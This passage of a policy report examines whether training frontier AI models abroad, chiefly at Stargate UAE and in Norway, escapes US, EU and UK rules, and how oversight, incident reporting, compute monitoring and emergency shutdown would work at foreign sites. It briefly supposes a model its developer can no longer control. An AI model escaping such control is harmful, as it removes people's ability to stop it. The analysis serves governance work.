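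The payments make it harder to trust a system in which a few political appointees decide who joins the list, under broad criteria and without published security standards. Clear requirements that any company could be tested against would address much of this criticism, whatever the officials' motives. The payments do not show that the UAE is an unsafe host.

Supporters of easy exports reply that if Washington refuses, the Gulf states will buy Chinese equipment for their data centres, and the United States will have no influence over how they use it. For now this argument is stronger for modest government systems than for sites of several gigawatts, which Soliman thought China could not yet supply.

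The United States can allow chip sales under strict licences, as it does for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi company Humain had to accept security conditions and a limit on quantity, but still extended its agreement with NVIDIA in October 2026. Saudi Arabia's choice so far suggests that a Gulf state will accept inspections and reporting to get the best chips, though it may accept more than other hosts would because it also wants American weapons and military protection.

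## Whether training abroad escapes domestic safety rules

Some people suspect that companies build data centres abroad to avoid laws on how developers must manage the dangers of their models. Moving abroad would do little to avoid the safety laws on the books at the end of 2026, because they apply to the developer or to the market where it offers its model, and training in Abu Dhabi changes neither. It could help a company avoid rules that no American legislature has passed yet, such as a limit on the size of training runs on US soil.

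### What each rule attaches to

| Rule | What it attaches to | Status in December 2026 | Effect of moving a training run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | In force since January 2026 | None for a developer based in California |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models developed, offered or run in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None if New Yorkers can use the model |
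| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | None if the developer sells in the EU |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Voluntary, with outside auditors due by 31 December | None on paper |
| US chip export rules | Chips, their users and their destination | In force, with major changes in July and November 2026 | Adds a licence requirement in some countries |
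| Moratoriums on new data centres | Buildings in one county or state | In force in some counties | Avoids the ban, but so does the next county |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could perform in a week or two. The definition does not mention where the computers are. If OpenAI started a run in Abu Dhabi, California would require the same documents from it as for a run in Texas. These include a public framework for managing catastrophic risks, which a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must write and follow.

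California courts normally presume that the state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer might argue that the state's safety rules don't cover training done abroad. The argument looks weak for OpenAI, because the duties consist mostly of writing, publishing and reporting, which the company would do from its San Francisco headquarters anyway. A foreign developer with no office in California would have a better case.

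The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this territorial limit could protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that lets judges strike down state laws that interfere too much with business in other states.

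A model trained in Abu Dhabi and offered to New Yorkers falls within the clause. An unreleased model might not, if the developer trained it abroad and no one in New York worked on it or used it. The developer could then leave it out of the quarterly summaries of internal risks that New York requires. California requires similar summaries without the territorial limit, so a Californian developer would gain little. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

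Companies that host data centres mostly fall outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other developers' models is not a frontier developer under the New York law. G42 and Nscale would therefore have no duties under that law for models that OpenAI or Microsoft run on their sites.

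The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for such a model's "physical infrastructure", which would include a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell.

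The Act extends to Norway through the European Economic Area, but it needs a Norwegian law to take effect there. The government published a draft in 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. That timetable makes little difference to OpenAI or Microsoft, because both sell models in the EU and must follow the Act for those models wherever they train them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, so it should also apply to what they do abroad. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI's contract with G42 will determine whether those auditors may enter a building that G42 owns.

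Congress may change these laws more than relocation does, since federal law can override state laws such as SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June to suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues considered the most serious in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, so even a model trained in Abu Dhabi would need approval for the American market.

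### The Getty case

In copyright law, the location of the computers can decide a case. Getty Images, an American photo agency, sued the English company Stability AI in London for copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. But Getty dropped its claim about training shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded in the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

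In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides agreed that the training took place in the United States and involved copying Getty's works (Adde, 2026). Researchers had accessed a cluster of Amazon's computers over the internet. British copyright law forbids unlicensed copying in Britain, so the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls the training's location fatal to the main copyright claim, even though some of Stability's developers worked in Britain.

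Getty then challenged the model's import into Britain instead of its training. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can be something made abroad in a way that would have been illegal in Britain. Getty argued that the model's weights were such a copy, but the judge disagreed because the weights do not store the pictures. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* concludes that developers can offer foreign-trained models in Britain without being liable under its copyright law, provided the models neither store nor reproduce protected works.

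The same judge did find some trade mark infringement. That claim concerned pictures with Getty's watermark that the model generated for users in Britain, so it did not matter where the model was trained.

Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Getty has permission to appeal on the import claim. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, selling a foreign-trained model in Britain could itself be illegal, and training abroad would offer much less protection. The appeal will not settle whether the training would have been illegal in Britain, because Getty withdrew that claim before the judge ruled.

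The case is weak evidence of companies' motives, because nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability chose American computers to avoid British law. Stability also did not escape copyright law entirely by training abroad. Pinsent Masons reports that Getty is also suing it in the United States and plans to use the British court's findings there.

If legislators see the gap in time, they can write rules that also cover training abroad. The EU AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training takes place.

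### Rules that relocation could escape

A rule about what happens inside American data centres would be easier to avoid. It might require a licence for large training runs, cap their size, pause them, or let inspectors check the machines. In 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. If Congress ordered a pause that covered only computers in the United States, a developer could continue training at a foreign site.

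Whether this would be worthwhile depends mainly on whether the foreign site already exists. On the earlier figures, a 1 GW site costs about $500 million a month in chips and buildings. Under a ban on large training runs, the developer could still use the site to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If this other work were worth half as much as the training, the ban would cost the developer $250 million a month.

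Suppose the developer responds by building a new site in Abu Dhabi and moving its chips there. The buildings and power equipment cost about $10 billion, a third of the usual $30 billion. Construction takes 31 months, Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE. The developer loses $250 million a month until the site opens, then needs another 40 months to earn back the $10 billion. Moving therefore pays only if the ban lasts at least 71 months.

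If the developer already has 1 GW abroad serving customers, it can train there and serve those customers from Texas instead. If the switch takes a month and the foreign site is idle during that time, it costs $500 million, which the developer earns back in two more months.

| Response to a ban on large training runs at home | Extra cost | Months until training resumes | Shortest ban that makes moving pay, if the ban costs $250 million a month | The same, if it costs $500 million a month |
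|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new 1 GW site abroad | $10 billion | 31 | 71 months | 51 months |
| Swap work with an existing 1 GW site | $0.5 billion | 1 | 3 months | 2 months |

The estimates leave out the resale value of the old buildings, which favours moving, and the security risks abroad, which count against it. They also leave out the cost of falling behind a competitor, which could be larger than everything else. Still, these omissions are too small to close the gap between three months and six years. No developer would build abroad to avoid a six-month pause, but one that had already built a site there for power could well use it.

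Developers will hardly be able to move frontier training abroad until Stargate UAE reaches its full 1 GW, probably in 2028. Legislators who want the power to limit training later should therefore decide before then how the limit would apply abroad.

Under chip export controls, the Commerce Department could license chips on the condition that nobody uses them for a training run that would be illegal in the United States. It could do this for Saudi Arabia now, but for the UAE and Norway it would first have to require American companies to get licences.

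The condition has to be in place before the chips arrive. A developer trying to get round a six-month pause with chips it already had could ignore the threat of losing later deliveries, although it would have to consider how the Commerce Department might retaliate.

A simpler remedy is a limit that binds the company wherever it trains. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 similarly forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. OpenAI's managers, most of its staff and much of its revenue are in the United States, so a court could enforce such a rule against it. Export controls would then matter mainly for foreign developers that use American chips.

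The penalty would also have to be much larger than today's. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. At $500 million a month, a developer that broke a rule to avoid a delay would recoup the fine in about an hour and a half. Such fines may be enough for a law that requires documents, because complying causes no delay and public embarrassment also deters violations. They would be far too small for a law that stopped a training run.

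### Has any developer moved?

There appears to be no public case of a developer moving training abroad because of a safety law. California's safety law, SB 53, is unlikely to have prompted the main foreign projects, Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway, because the companies behind them announced both months before the governor signed it at the end of September 2025. An earlier, stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, might have worried the companies, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

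The choice of Norway also suggests that avoiding safety law is not the motive, because Norway adopts most EU market rules. In 2024 Transformer gave burdensome regulation, along with energy, as a reason for building abroad, but its examples concerned permission to use land and power.

Companies have threatened to leave places over AI rules, but mostly by moving their sales or offices. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help companies avoid the bill, because it covered any company doing business in California.

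These threats were easy to make and came while legislators were still deciding, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do. The fact that companies have not moved is also weak evidence, because no American law has yet placed much of a burden on developers.

### What polluting factories did

Economists have for decades studied a similar question, the pollution haven hypothesis. This is the idea that when one country makes factories pay to clean up their pollution, they move to a country that does not.

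Some firms do expand abroad in response to domestic regulation. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) compared American multinationals that the Clean Air Act affected to different degrees, and found that the law caused regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. If these firms had been looking for the weakest rules, one would expect them to favour developing countries, but they did not. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. It attributed about a tenth of the average industry's growth in trade to the cost of regulation.

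Effects within the United States may be larger. Greenstone (2002) found that counties with strict air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to counties without them. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, as a data centre facing a local ban would.

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Ederington, Levinson and Minier, helps explain why the international effects are modest. Pollution control is a small part of total cost for most industries. The most polluting industries also tend to be the hardest to move, because their plants are expensive and their products are heavy. Regulation had a stronger effect on industries that could move easily.

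AI training resembles both groups. A data centre is as hard to move as a steelworks, but training can move to another data centre within weeks, and a courier can carry the finished model in a pocket. The research therefore suggests that today's paperwork duties, which are cheap to meet, should push almost no training abroad, while a costly limit on training could push a lot of it abroad once there is spare capacity there.

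A country that drives away a polluting factory gets cleaner air, because much of the pollution stays near the factory. But if a developer trains a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi and releases it worldwide, Americans face the same danger as if it had trained the model in Texas. The US government therefore has a strong reason to regulate the release as well as the training.

### Oversight in practice

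A law can apply abroad and still be hard to enforce there. But American oversight is already weak at home, so moving abroad loses less of it than one might expect. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to enter a data centre, in California or anywhere else, so the state relies on what the developer reports in writing.

The developer does not have to report where its computers are. New York requires it to file the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, but the statute does not mention data centres. The state's new AI office can ask for more information, and could easily add a list of sites that hold frontier weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the location of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

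#### Incidents and security

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to believe one has happened, while California gives them 15 days from discovering one. At a foreign site, the landlord's technicians may notice an incident before the developer does. If they don't tell the developer, it has nothing to report, so its contract with the landlord should require technicians to notify it immediately.

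Most thefts of model weights would not count as critical safety incidents anyway, because both states include stolen weights in the definition only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy copied OpenAI's weights, whether in Abu Dhabi or in Texas, the company would not have to tell either state until someone was injured or killed, unless the theft met another part of the definition.

The developer's own framework is a better way to enforce security abroad. Both laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow that description. If OpenAI promised strict access controls and then ignored them in Abu Dhabi, California's attorney general could sue. But OpenAI could avoid this by publishing weaker promises first, as long as it justified the change. The duty also covers only unreleased weights, whereas a site that serves customers mainly holds released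 ones.

#### Court orders and whistleblowers

An American court can order OpenAI's managers in San Francisco to produce logs stored in Abu Dhabi, and punish them if they refuse. It has no such power over G42's technicians, and it would need the UAE's help to seize a server in Abu Dhabi.

Training abroad can leave potential whistleblowers unprotected. SB 53 protects a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. This covers a safety researcher in San Francisco who studies a model running in Abu Dhabi, but not a technician who works for the data centre's landlord and may be the only person to see someone open a server rack at night. The UAE also punishes people who reveal secrets they learned through their work, and a foreign technician who loses the job may lose the right to stay in the country.

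#### Testing, monitoring and stopping a model

Government testing depends least on location. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, can send questions to a model over the internet, as its British counterpart does with American models. Testers need the developer's cooperation more than access to the chips' location. But they can test only models they know about, and a developer might not mention one it uses only for its own research.

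Investigators have a harder time finding out what runs on the machines when they are abroad. At home, a utility's records, the cloud company's logs and former employees can help them. In Abu Dhabi, the state owns the utility and G42 probably owns the chips. Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the more compute a country has abroad, the less it can do to make sure people use it responsibly. He was talking about influence in general, but his point seems to apply most to unannounced training runs, which leave few traces outside the building.

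Someone may have to stop a model that its developer can no longer control. At a site in Texas, American officials could have the power cut within minutes. In Abu Dhabi, they would have to persuade the Emirati authorities, who might want proof first or depend on the same computers for public services. The developer could shut the model down remotely if its own controls still worked, but they might not. The two governments could agree on a procedure in advance with little effort.

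### Could a host add oversight?

The host country can hinder oversight, but it can also act as a second regulator, since an accident would harm its reputation. A developer with data centres in two countries has to satisfy both governments, and each may notice something the other missed.

The UAE may soon have a kind of monitoring that OpenAI's computers at Abilene, Texas, appear to lack. The system G42 has promised Washington is meant to detect forbidden customers, not dangerous models, but much of the same data could show how many chips worked together and for how long. Officials could use that to estimate the size of a training run and compare it with what the developer had reported.

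Tim Fist described a broader version of this idea to Transformer as "chips-for-peace". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Host countries would receive chips in return for security commitments, new reporting duties or visits by inspectors. The US government might find it easier to impose inspections this way than to pass a law for sites at home, because it can withhold chips from foreign buyers. It now has more of that bargaining power in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE.

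A host country's oversight is more useful when its regulators are independent of the project. Norway's regulators do not own the site in Narvik. In Abu Dhabi, a regulator trying to stop an unsafe training run would be acting against the interests of Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser. Transformer points out that a host also gains influence over safety rules and who may use the chips, and it could use that influence to ask for fewer safeguards.

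An agreement with the host country could reduce this problem by giving American inspectors the right to enter the data centre and get their own readings from the chips, so that they would not have to rely on an Emirati regulator's judgement.
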